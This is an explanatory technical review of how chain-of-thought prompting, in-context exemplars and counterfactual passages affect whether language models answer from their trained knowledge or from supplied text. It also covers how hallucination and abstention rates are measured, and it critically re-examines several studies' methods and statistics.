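# Chain-of-thought prompting, internal knowledge and supplied input: what changes, and whether hallucination falls

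## What do chain of thought, internal knowledge and supplied input mean?

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model to write out intermediate steps before it gives its final answer. A language model is a neural network that continues text. It takes the text so far (the prompt), assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, appends it and repeats. The model computes those probabilities using numbers called weights, which are set during training and normally stay fixed while people use the model. An answer to a factual question can therefore draw on information stored in the weights and on information in the prompt. Chain-of-thought prompting became known for its results on arithmetic, where the model has to work out the answer. It is much less obvious that writing out steps should help a model recall a fact.

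### From worked examples to models trained to reason

In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few solved examples, called exemplars, before the question. A standard exemplar is a question followed by its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added the reasoning steps before the answer. One of their exemplars asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3. The standard version gives only the answer, 11, while the worked version first notes that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model then has to work out how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. It wrongly answers 27 after the standard exemplar, but after the worked one it writes 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

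Eight examples of this sort more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. The gains appeared only in models of around 100 billion weights; smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored lower than when they wrote no steps. On single-step problems, scores barely changed or fell. This matters here because most of the factual questions researchers use to test recall are also single-step.

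Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, then replaced the exemplars with one sentence, "Let's think step by step". This method, called zero-shot chain of thought, runs the model twice. The first run produces the steps. The second takes the question, those steps and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", and produces the answer. With one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, the method raised accuracy on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%, compared with 48.7% for eight worked exemplars. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

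Developers have since trained reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before answering, whether or not the user asks for one. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) includes examples of both approaches. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 think by default, while GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 need a prompt to do something similar. Prompting can still help reasoning models slightly. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), adding "think step-by-step" raised the score of one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, by 1.1 and 1.3 points on two sets of factual questions, but gave no benefit on maths.

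In some reasoning models, called hybrid models, a control token or system instruction turns the chain of thought on or off. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) uses three of them: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The weights are the same in both modes, so a difference in the answers cannot come from one mode having learned more facts. Not every "thinking" option allows this comparison. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card lists the fast and thinking versions as separate models, so a gap between those two could come from their training.

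A related experiment leaves thinking on and varies the amount. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) does this with an effort setting for some models and a token budget for others. For a third group, it appends the word "Wait" whenever the model is about to stop. Such an experiment can find no benefit from more thinking even where switching thinking on helps.

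### An answer that depends on the model's own text

The arrangement has a compact mathematical form, which Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) write down in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*:

P(r, a | X, q) = P(r | X, q) · P(a | X, q, r)

Here q is the question, and X is the set of exemplars, each made of a question, a rationale and an answer. The trace r is the chain of thought the model produces, and a is its final answer. The left side is the probability of getting that trace together with that answer. The right side splits this into the probability of the trace given the exemplars and the question, and the probability of the answer given the exemplars, the question and the trace. With zero-shot prompting or a reasoning model, X is empty.

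So the answer depends on text the model has just written. Suppose someone asks a model who designed a certain bridge. In half of its attempts, the trace mentions other bridges by the same engineer, and the model then names the right person 80% of the time. In the other half, the trace discusses a rival firm, and the model is right only 10% of the time. Overall, it is right in 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 45% of attempts. The weights and the question are the same in every attempt, but the chance of a correct answer is 80% or 10% depending on the trace.

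The equation is the chain rule of probability, so it would hold even for a model that wrote nonsense. Whether the trace makes any difference has to be tested by experiment, because the second factor could be the same for every r. The equation does show why a trace makes it harder to separate memory from prompt. A fact in the trace came from the weights, but when the model writes its answer, that fact is also text in its context, much like a passage that a user pasted in.

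### Two places an answer can come from

Internal knowledge means the facts a model can produce from its trained weights. Supplied input is the passage, document or image placed in the prompt. Papers usually call internal knowledge "parametric knowledge" and the information in the supplied input "contextual knowledge". Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) define both terms in roughly this way in *DisentQA*. They concede that "knowledge" may be too human a word for a network that predicts tokens, but keep it because it is useful.

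Internal knowledge and supplied input are harder to measure than to define, because an answer doesn't show where its content came from. In *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024) classify a response sentence by sentence. They give GPT-4o a few facts about the Boeing 717 (a jet airliner, two engines, two columns of seats) and ask it to tell them about the aircraft. The response repeats those facts and adds that the plane can carry up to 117 passengers. Nothing in the prompt implies that number, so they class the sentence as parametric, meaning that it came from internal knowledge. The rule is practical but crude, since a made-up passenger count would also be classed as parametric. The same group acknowledges in *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) that the category includes new inferences and generalisations as well as remembered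 facts.

A cleaner test makes the supplied input conflict with the model's internal knowledge. For example, a tester could ask "Which river flows through Vienna?" of a model that has learned the right answer.

| Setting | Passage in the prompt | Answer from internal knowledge | Answer from the supplied input |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | none | the Danube | none |
| True passage | "Vienna lies on the Danube." | the Danube | the Danube |
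| Counterfactual passage | "Vienna lies on the Rhine." | the Danube | the Rhine |

Papers call a question in the no-passage setting a closed-book question, because the model has no text to consult and no search tool. With a true passage, the passage and the model's internal knowledge both point to "the Danube", so the experimenter can't tell which one the model used. Only the counterfactual passage, altered to contradict a fact the model probably knows, makes the two sources point to different answers. Even then, a model may answer "the Elbe", which matches neither. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) labels such answers separately so that they do not inflate the count for either source.

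Most counterfactual passages come from automatic swaps. Neeman and colleagues replace every occurrence of the answer with another name of the same type. One of their passages replaces Ukraine with Brazil, so that Brazil borders Poland, Romania and Belarus. In *Understanding QA generation*, Azmary, Kayes and colleagues (2026) swap people for people and places for places for a Bangla dataset, and change only the last digit of a year so that the new date stays plausible. They made about 6,300 passages this way and had human reviewers check them.

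A swap of this kind creates a conflict between the passage and the model's internal knowledge only if the model had already learned the original fact. Otherwise, an answer taken from the passage shows only that the model can extract information from text. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), which studies a way of loading passages into add-on weights instead of the prompt, therefore alters only facts that the unaided model already answers correctly. Results from studies without that check are harder to interpret.

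### False answers and ungrounded answers

Whether "the Rhine" is a mistake and "the Danube" is correct depends on what the user wanted. Someone who asks what a contract or a novel contains wants an answer that follows the supplied input, whatever the model learned elsewhere. Grounding and hallucination are separate standards for judging an answer. Grounding is the degree to which the supplied input supports the answer, whether or not that input is true. Hallucination is a false statement given as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines it similarly, as "plausible but false statements generated by language models."

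In the Vienna example, a model that answers "the Rhine" after reading the counterfactual passage gives a false but fully grounded answer, while "the Danube" would be true but ungrounded. Tao and colleagues make both points, but elsewhere in *Lost-in-the-Later* they describe hallucination as content that deviates from the provided context. That usage is common, so two papers can both report "less hallucination" when one has measured truth and the other has measured agreement with a supplied passage.

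### Counting right, wrong and withheld answers

Grounding does not apply to closed-book questions, and truth is easier to check. The standard set is SimpleQA, from Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. It has 4,326 short questions with a single answer each, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut it down to 1,000 cleaner questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. Both sets are hard on purpose. SimpleQA includes a question only if at least one of four OpenAI model responses got it wrong, and Haas and colleagues also removed questions that all the leading models they checked had answered correctly. Error figures from these sets are useful for comparing models or settings, but they are a poor guide to how often a chatbot is wrong in ordinary use.

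A grader sorts each response into one of three outcomes, and these add up to the whole:

correct + wrong + abstained = 100%

Abstention means declining to answer, for example with "I don't know". The hallucination ratio is wrong answers as a share of all questions asked. The error rate per attempt is wrong answers as a share of the questions the model tried to answer. These two measures can move quite differently, as an example with 100 imaginary questions shows.

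| Model's behaviour | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination ratio | Error rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 40 | 60 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| Abstains on 50 questions at random | 20 | 30 | 50 | 30% | 60% |
| Abstains on 50 it would have got wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 | 10% | 20% |

In the second row, the hallucination ratio halves because the model attempts half as many questions. Its error rate per attempt is unchanged, and it gives 20 fewer correct answers. In the third row, abstention works as one would hope. The hallucination ratio equals the share of questions attempted times the error rate per attempt, so a fall in either factor can lower it. Zhao and colleagues attribute most of the changes they see under longer thinking to the share of questions attempted.

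Which of two models has the higher error rate can depend on whether the rate covers all questions or only those the model answered. In the SimpleQA results of Wei and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku was wrong on 19.6% of all questions and GPT-4o on 60.8%. But Haiku declined three questions in four, and when it did answer, it was wrong about 79% of the time, against about 61% for GPT-4o.

In OpenAI's comparison of two reasoning models on SimpleQA, abstention explains most of the drop in wrong answers, but the later model was also more accurate when it did answer. o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions, answered 24% correctly and answered 75% incorrectly. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and answered 26% incorrectly. The error rate on attempted questions fell from about 76% to 54%. Had it stayed at 76%, the extra abstention alone would have reduced wrong answers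 to about 36% of all questions.

Comparing reports also requires checking the denominator. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) calculates its "hallucination rate" by dividing wrong answers by all responses that were not fully correct, including abstentions. The first row of the table scores 100% by that formula, and the second scores 37.5%. GPT-5 at high effort has a rate of 81% and an accuracy of 39%, which means it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly.

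### Sampling more than once

Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers on different tries. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give the usual way to estimate it. Draw n answers to a question, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

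pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the chance that a random handful of k answers contains only wrong ones. The final score is the average over all questions.

Suppose a model answers one question 10 times and is right twice. Then pass@1 is 1 − 8/10, or 20%. For k = 3, there are 120 possible sets of three answers, 56 of which contain no correct answer, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. Sampling just three answers and checking whether any is correct would estimate the same quantity with far more noise.

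Users do not benefit directly from a high pass@k. Chen and colleagues point out that it is equivalent to having an oracle, who already knows which answers pass, choose the best of k. On their programming problems, one model solved 37.7% with a single sample and 77.5% when they used tests to pick a working program from 100 samples. When they instead picked the sample with the highest average log-probability, without using the tests, it solved 44.5%. Factual questions come with no such tests. Pass@k also does not penalise false answers, so 99 confident wrong answers and one right one count as a success at k = 100.

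The measure does capture reach, meaning whether the model can produce a correct answer at all. Gekhman and colleagues use it this way, with k up to 100. Random guessing can look like reach when there are few possible answers. A model that guessed months at random would hit the right one within 12 tries about 65% of the time. To make lucky hits much less likely, they limited one of their two question sets to relations with many possible answers.

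## Can examples in the prompt override what a model already believes?

An exemplar shows a model what form its answer should take and pairs a question with a particular answer. That answer usually agrees with the model's internal knowledge, so a good score doesn't show whether the model relied on the exemplar or on what it already knew. Researchers separate the two by putting wrong answers in the exemplars and checking whether the model's own answers change.

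### The flipped-label test

Most of these tests use classification, where the model has to give a text one of a few labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. The tester takes some labelled reviews, swaps every label so that an enthusiastic review is labelled "negative", and then adds a new review without a label. The model will label the new review correctly if it relies on the ordinary meaning of the words, but will give the opposite label if it follows the examples.

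The tester marks the answers against the true labels, so following the exemplars shows up as low accuracy. A model that scores 80% with correct exemplars would score 20% if it reversed every answer. With two labels, random guessing gives about 50%. Accuracy well above 50% means the model mostly kept to the labels' ordinary meaning, and accuracy well below 50% means it mostly followed the exemplars. A score close to 50% is hard to interpret because the model may be guessing, following the exemplars on half the questions, or giving the same label every time.

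In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the exemplar labels in six two-label tasks, with 16 exemplars per label. The average accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with every label flipped. Smaller models' accuracy changed much less and often stayed above chance. Jerry Wei and colleagues concluded that only large models can override what the label words mean.

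Their evidence that size matters is weaker than that suggests. Accuracy for the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, fell only to the guessing level, and they counted the model as "small" because it behaved like the small ones. Their comparison of PaLM models is cleaner because those differ only in size, with accuracy falling as low as 31%. But Flan-PaLM, which is PaLM with extra training on following instructions, did not fall below the guessing level at any size.

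They also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which removes the meaning of the label words without contradicting it. Small models lost far more accuracy than large ones, so the small models had relied on the words "positive" and "negative". The extra training helped here, and the 8-billion-weight Flan-PaLM beat the plain PaLM of the same size by 9.6 points. The training had made the model better at learning an arbitrary rule, but less likely to follow one that contradicted the label words.

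The small-model results fit an earlier finding in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min and colleagues, 2022). Giving exemplars random labels barely reduced accuracy, which suggested that exemplars mainly show a model the format and the range of possible answers. Random labels are a different test from flipped ones, though, because they contain no consistent rule to follow.

The finding has not always held. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, repeated the set-up with seven newer models of only about 1 billion weights. On tasks such as detecting hate speech, accuracy varied considerably with the share of correct exemplars. When none or only a quarter of the exemplars were correct, adding more exemplars made the models perform worse.

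They also report that all seven models could learn flipped labels, but a model could pass their test by guessing at random. They scored answers against the flipped labels and counted any gain over the score with no exemplars. A model that normally gets 90% right would start at 10% on that scale, and random guessing between two labels would raise its score to about 50%.

### An override rate that could only be zero

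Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights on eight classification tasks, using up to eight exemplars. The paper concludes that models of this size cannot flip their labels. Its main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for every model and task. The rate has this definition:

override rate = P(answer = true label and answer = inverted label)

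The inverted label is always different from the true one. On two-label tasks the labels swap, and on tasks with three or four labels each one moves to the next. No answer can match both the true and inverted labels, so the rate would be zero for any model, including one that reversed every answer. The rate therefore can't support the paper's conclusion.

The share of answers that match the inverted labels is more informative. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with eight inverted exemplars, it was 52.6% on SST-2 and 51.6% on IMDB, two sets of film reviews, which is about what random guessing would produce. But these figures are just 100% minus the accuracies of 47.4% and 48.4%, because Krishna Kumar left out answers that matched neither label, and every other wrong answer on a two-label task matches the inverted label.

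The exemplars clearly did something, because the model was right on more than 90% of both sets without them. Whether they taught it the reversed rule or just confused it is harder to say. The accuracies at each number of exemplars help a little. These are for SST-2:

| Model | No exemplars | 8 correct | 1 inverted | 2 inverted | 4 inverted | 8 inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 90.5% | 91.9% | 78.5% | 83.4% | 66.4% | 37.4% |
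| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.4% | 92.5% | 86.6% | 76.4% | 68.6% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 94.1% | 90.7% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% | 81.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 89.6% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 85.0% | 73.0% | 63.0% |

With eight inverted exemplars, the base Llama model gave the inverted label 62.6% of the time, so it partially flipped even though it supposedly can't. It also flipped more than the instruction-trained version, as the Flan-PaLM results would predict. Accuracy in three of the four rows was still falling steeply at eight exemplars, where the experiment stopped. Jerry Wei and colleagues had used 32 for a two-label task. More exemplars would probably have pushed some of these models further below 50%, though Gemma-3-4B shows that not every small model flips this easily.

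Tasks with more labels make it easier to tell whether inverted exemplars flip a model's answers or only make them less accurate. On AG News, which has four news topics, eight inverted exemplars cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 76.0% to 43.9%. Only 20.8% of its answers matched the inverted labels, below the 25% expected from guessing, so the exemplars hurt the model's performance without getting it to adopt the new rule.

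Exemplars with wrong labels can even help. On QQP, a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, the same model scored 40.6% with no exemplars, 78.4% with eight correctly labelled ones and 71.6% with eight whose labels were inverted. Most of the gain from correctly labelled exemplars therefore can't have come from the labels being correct. Perhaps the exemplars showed the model how to use the answer words, which is close to what Min and colleagues had proposed.

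### Wrong answers and wrong steps in worked exemplars

In Krishna Kumar's experiment, the models could write at most three tokens, so they had no room for a chain of thought. Yang and colleagues tested few-shot chain of thought and corrupted the exemplars in two ways. False-answer exemplars keep the correct steps but end with a wrong answer, while false-rationale exemplars have wrong steps but end with the right answer. For the GSM8K maths word problems, they made the steps wrong by swapping plus with minus and multiplication with division. The tennis-ball exemplar would then contain "5 − 6 = 11".

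The two other tasks were Date Understanding, which asks about calendar dates, and Coin Flip. In Coin Flip, a coin starts heads up, several people either flip it or leave it alone, and the model says whether it is still heads up. The false answers for Coin Flip were all reversed, from "yes" to "no" or "no" to "yes". The false answers were random numbers for GSM8K and random dates for Date Understanding.

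With four or five exemplars, neither kind of error made much difference, which agrees with earlier studies. The gap opened as the number rose to 40:

| Task | Effect of false answers | Effect of false steps |
|---|---|---|
| Coin Flip | steepest fall in accuracy, with answers flipping | fairly stable |
| Date Understanding | gradual fall, by nearly half at 40 | accuracy halved at 40 |
| GSM8K | gradual fall, by nearly half at 40 | accuracy halved at 40 |

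Yang and colleagues describe the Coin Flip result as systematic label flipping by a model with 8 billion weights, which they say challenges the view that only large models can do this. They argue that internal knowledge dominates when the prompt has few exemplars, and that the prompt gains influence as exemplars are added. This fits the table of inverted labels above, although the two experiments also differ in whether the model wrote out steps.

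"Override" describes Coin Flip well, where the exemplars all imply the same rule, which is to work out the answer and then say the opposite. The word doesn't fit GSM8K and the date questions as well, because random answers imply no rule that a model could apply to a new problem. The fall in accuracy on those tasks shows disruption, not that the model replaced its arithmetic with something it had learned from the prompt.

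Some of the damage at 40 exemplars could also come from prompt length. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), replacing random exemplars with ones retrieved to suit the question cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. Reducing the retrieved exemplars until the prompt was as short as before brought accuracy back to about 68.1%. In some of the failures, the model had answered a question from one of the exemplars instead. Length can't fully explain what Yang and colleagues found, because the gap between correct and corrupted exemplars also widened. Correct exemplars can also lower accuracy. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026), Qiu, Peng and colleagues changed the inputs of exemplars while keeping every answer correct, and accuracy still fell substantially in some cases, especially for smaller models.

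Yang and colleagues also gave models maths problems after exemplars from unrelated tasks, such as Coin Flip or questions about sport. The models still did maths, and their answers contained plenty of numbers and operators. But they copied the exemplars' writing style, using more connecting words such as "so" and "therefore", and fewer verbs. With some of these mismatched exemplars, the models were nearly as accurate as with maths exemplars, and clearly more accurate than when they were only told to think step by step. These were base models, not trained to follow instructions, so even an irrelevant exemplar may have helped by showing them that a worked solution was wanted.

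### Do stronger models still use exemplars?

Newer models usually write out their steps without being shown how. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested several model families on maths problems, including Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion weights. After they fixed a scoring script that misread answers given without worked examples, adding examples improved the stronger models' accuracy little or not at all. Replacing half of the tokens in the examples with "XXX" could leave the 72-billion-weight model's accuracy the same or slightly higher. Older models, such as LLaMA2-7B, still benefited from examples.

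In Cheng and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B got 183 GSM8K problems wrong without exemplars and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 problems were wrong both times. The exemplars changed which problems it got wrong but barely changed the total. Cheng and colleagues infer that strong models tend to ignore the exemplars, but these counts seem to support a weaker claim.

Examples can also lower accuracy. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, found that Mathstral, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in maths, solved 83.8% of GSM8K problems from the question alone and at best 74.2% with examples from the dataset. With examples it had written itself, it reached 83.6%, so the loss seems to come mostly from imitating an unfamiliar style. The general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B did need some prompting. It scored 67.3% from the question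 alone, at best 80.3% with dataset examples, and 81.4% with "Let's think step by step". The paper is from August 2026, but all three of its models date from 2024.

Exemplars can still help reasoning models, which complicates the idea that they stop mattering as models improve. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, put up to 128 worked exemplars in the prompt. On maths problems, extra exemplars could worsen the performance of Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-weight model without reasoning training, while the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 improved steadily. With thinking on, Qwen3-14B scored 66.2% on geometry with 16 exemplars and 73.1% with 128, and its chain of thought became about a quarter shorter. With thinking off, it scored 65.8% with 128. The order of the exemplars also mattered more as their number grew, which suggests that the models were not ignoring them.

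A reasoning model can follow an example too closely. *From Harm to Help*, a 2025 paper, describes a model given a worked problem about using the digits 1 to 8 to build two four-digit numbers as close together as possible. The solution splits the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18. The next problem uses the same digits but is about divisibility by 22. The model reuses the split and misses the conditions that decide divisibility.

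The effect of adding examples varies with the model, even on the same task. In *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), a test of calculations with dates and clock times, eight examples raised Gemma-2-9B's score from 12.0% to 41.4%. GPT-5-nano did best with two examples, at 76.6%, and dropped to 65.8% with eight.

### From labels to facts

An experiment with images tests more directly whether supplied input can override internal knowledge. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) edited pictures to contradict what a model would expect, for example by giving a peacock three legs. Models often answer two when asked how many legs are visible. The examples in the prompt were other pictures, some ordinary and some edited, with correct answers. With thinking off, including 16 examples raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen3-VL model by 27.2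 points on edited pictures and by 2.9 points on ordinary ones. The gains were smaller for models with 4 or 8 billion weights.

Those exemplars show that the answer should come from the picture, but they don't contain the answer for the peacock, so the model still has to be able to read the picture. When the researchers asked for counts of 8 to 16 simple shapes, with no familiar animal to mislead the model, exemplars didn't reliably help.

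Most of the other evidence concerns classification, arithmetic and symbolic puzzles, so applying it to factual recall is an inference. One reason for caution is that reversing a two-way label leaves only one possible wrong answer, while a factual question can have many. If the exemplars say that the capital of France is Lyon and the capital of Japan is Osaka, a model might learn to name a large city that isn't the capital, but the prompt doesn't determine whether the answer for Australia should be Sydney or Melbourne.

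The closest to a direct test comes from Wang, Tse and Zhu, who included recall tasks such as matching countries to their capitals. They report that adding examples generally lowered scores when most of the examples were wrong. But their models only had to choose from a list of the answers in the dataset, and a lower score doesn't show whether a model had lost access to the right capital or had learned to avoid it. A counterfactual passage is a clearer test because it states the replacement answer.

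## What does chain of thought do when the passage contradicts what the model knows?

Azmary and colleagues gave four models counterfactual passages, with and without chain of thought. On these passages, one model's score for answers from memory rose from 0.27 without chain of thought to 0.74 with it, out of 1. They conclude that reasoning steps let a model separate its internal knowledge from a false passage. But another explanation fits their scores at least as well, which is that without the steps the models often failed to give a usable answer from memory, whether or not the passage was true.

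### One question, two answers

The BanglaCQA dataset combines about 14,900 true passages in Bangla with 6,303 that a script altered by swapping names, dates and numbers. Two of the researchers and two paid reviewers checked every altered example, and all four agreed on 94.6% of them.

The models were Qwen-2.5 (32 billion parameters), a version of DeepSeek-R1 (32 billion), Mistral Small 3 (24 billion) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion). In a single response to each question, a model had to give a passage answer, taken strictly from the text, and a memory answer, which ignored the text.

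In one altered passage, a basketball team has 9 players. In the published trace, the model finds the 9, writes that it "seems off", and adds that a team has 5 players on the court. It then raises the possibility that the passage could mean the whole squad. It finally gives 9 as the answer from the passage and 5 as the answer from memory.

Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how closely its meaning matched a reference answer. The table shows Gemini's average scores. GPT-4.1's were similar.

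| Model and prompt | Passage answer, true passage | Memory answer, true passage | Passage answer, altered passage | Memory answer, altered passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, few-shot | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Qwen-2.5, chain of thought | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-R1, few-shot | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek-R1, chain of thought | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3, few-shot | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.24 |
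| Llama 3.3, chain of thought | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Mistral Small 3, few-shot | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| Mistral Small 3, chain of thought | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

Answers based on the passage also improved. Qwen-2.5's score for these answers rose from 0.79 to 0.86 on altered passages, so chain of thought did not simply shift the model's reliance from the passage to its memory. The models got better either at keeping the two sources apart or at an unusual task that requires two answers.

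### Were the models copying the passage?

Azmary and colleagues favour the explanation that the models got better at separating the sources. In their account, a model without steps never checks whether the passage is plausible, so it repeats the passage's false answer as its memory answer. Steps can help it detect the conflict, as in the basketball trace. They also cite a theoretical result about what transformers can compute without intermediate steps, though that result concerns long sequential computations, not recall.

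The true passages offer a check on this account because their two reference answers agree. A model that copied the passage into both slots would score about as well on memory answers as on passage answers. Qwen-2.5 with few-shot prompting scored 0.88 on passage answers but 0.35 on memory answers. If copied answers also score 0.88, copying can account for at most about 40% of its memory answers (0.35/0.88), and only if all the others scored zero.

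BanglaCQA does contain a clear case of copying. Azmary and colleagues also trained some much smaller models on the task, and one of them, BanglaT5 Base, learned only from true passages. Its memory answers look very different from Qwen-2.5's:

| Model | Memory answer, true passage | Memory answer, altered passage |
|---|---|---|
| BanglaT5 Base, trained on true passages | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| Qwen-2.5, few-shot | 0.35 | 0.27 |
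| Qwen-2.5, chain of thought | 0.81 | 0.74 |

BanglaT5 Base performs well when the passage is true and much worse when it is false, as expected of a model that copies from the passage. Qwen-2.5 with few-shot prompting performs badly in both cases.

Blank or malformed answers would produce that pattern. A model might give only the answer from the passage, or write "None", which the chain-of-thought prompt allowed when a model could not answer from memory. The scoring software might also miss an answer that was there. Azmary and colleagues report average scores but not how many answers were empty or unreadable.

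As a rough check, suppose few-shot prompting produces a usable memory answer only some of the time, and those answers are as good as the ones written with chain of thought. For Qwen-2.5, the usable share estimated from scores on true passages is 0.35/0.81, or 43%. Its memory answers on altered passages should then score 43% of 0.74, or 0.32. The actual score was 0.27. For DeepSeek-R1, Llama and Mistral, the same calculation gives 0.28, 0.22 and 0.29, and the actual scores were 0.31, 0.24 and 0.25.

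These estimates are close, considering they assume that the passage's truth doesn't affect whether the answer is usable. They don't prove that the missing answers were blank, since vague or irrelevant ones would also score badly. They also don't rule out some copying, which could explain why Qwen-2.5 and Mistral did slightly worse than estimated.

The gains also count against the copying account. Averaged over the four models, memory answers improved by 0.44 on true passages and by 0.39 on altered ones, whereas the gains should have come mainly on altered passages if chain of thought worked by exposing false ones.

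Better recall probably can't explain the jump either. *BEnQA* (Shafayat, Hasan and colleagues) tested models on about 5,000 school exam questions in Bengali and English. Chain of thought helped mostly with questions that required reasoning, and much less with factual ones. BanglaCQA has no closed-book scores, which would have shown how many of the facts each model knew before it read a passage.

### Two prompts with more than one difference

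Besides asking for steps, the chain-of-thought prompt includes instructions for handling errors in the passage. Its system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the user's message, says that a word, year or number in the passage may be wrong. The model is told to keep the error in the passage answer and correct it in the memory answer. The prompt also includes a worked example in which the passage names Chattogram as the capital of Bangladesh, so the passage answer is Chattogram and the memory answer is Dhaka.

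Neither the few-shot user prompt nor the chain-of-thought user prompt contains this warning, so the comparison is fair on this point only if the few-shot system prompt contains it too. If it doesn't, only the models with chain of thought were told to expect the kind of error that the script planted. In the basketball trace, the model refers to its instructions several times, including when it decides to report the 9 "regardless of whether it's correct or not".

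DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, so it normally writes out its reasoning whichever prompt it gets, and Azmary and colleagues don't describe preventing this. Yet its few-shot memory answers scored only 0.31 on altered passages, about the same as the other models'. If it did write out its reasoning, reasoning steps alone were not enough to produce good memory answers. It might also have hit the 1,500-token limit before reaching its second answer, which would again be a format failure.

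Qwen-2.5 may have the same problem. The caption of the basketball trace credits it to "QwQ-2.5-32B", which is not one of the four models, and QwQ is a reasoning model from the same developer. If the Qwen-2.5 scores came from QwQ, half of the models were reasoning models.

The significance tests show that the improvement was consistent across the four models, but they can't show what caused it, because every model got the same two prompts. Azmary and colleagues report p-values below 0.01 and a Cohen's d of up to 13.24, where 0.8 usually counts as a large effect. But each test has only four data points, one average gain per model. Cohen's d here is the mean gain divided by the spread of the gains, so it becomes huge when all the models improve by similar amounts.

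The reference answers also have flaws, although these are too small to explain the main result. People checked 200 answers and judged about 4% to be more accurate than the reference and about 7% to be different but also valid. One true passage says that the Earth's axis is tilted at 66.5 degrees, measured from the plane of its orbit. Qwen-2.5 lost marks for answering from memory with the more familiar 23.5 degrees, which is the same tilt measured from the vertical.

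Even with matched prompts, this test would measure how well a model separates two sources when asked to. Someone who pastes in the basketball passage and asks how many players a team has wants one answer, and the trace doesn't show whether the model would have said 5 or 9.

### Instructions and plausibility

Studies that ask for a single answer come closer to that situation. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 questions about films, books and people, such as who directed a particular film. Each model first answered without a passage, then saw a sentence giving a different answer, chosen at random from people or things of the right type.

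Jeripity Venkata argues that the outcome depends on three different things in three situations, or "regimes":

- When the model simply sees a passage and a question, the quality of the passage matters most.
- When the model has already given its own answer, what matters most is how well it knows the fact. Jeripity Venkata estimates this from how often people view the relevant Wikipedia page.
- When the prompt specifies which source to use, that instruction matters most.

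The table shows how often each model adopted the contradicting answer. "Obscure" and "famous" are the bottom and top thirds of the questions by page views. The last column comes from a separate set of 100 questions.

| Model | Sentence alone, obscure | Sentence alone, famous | After its own answer, obscure | After its own answer, famous | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 5% |
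| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 6% |
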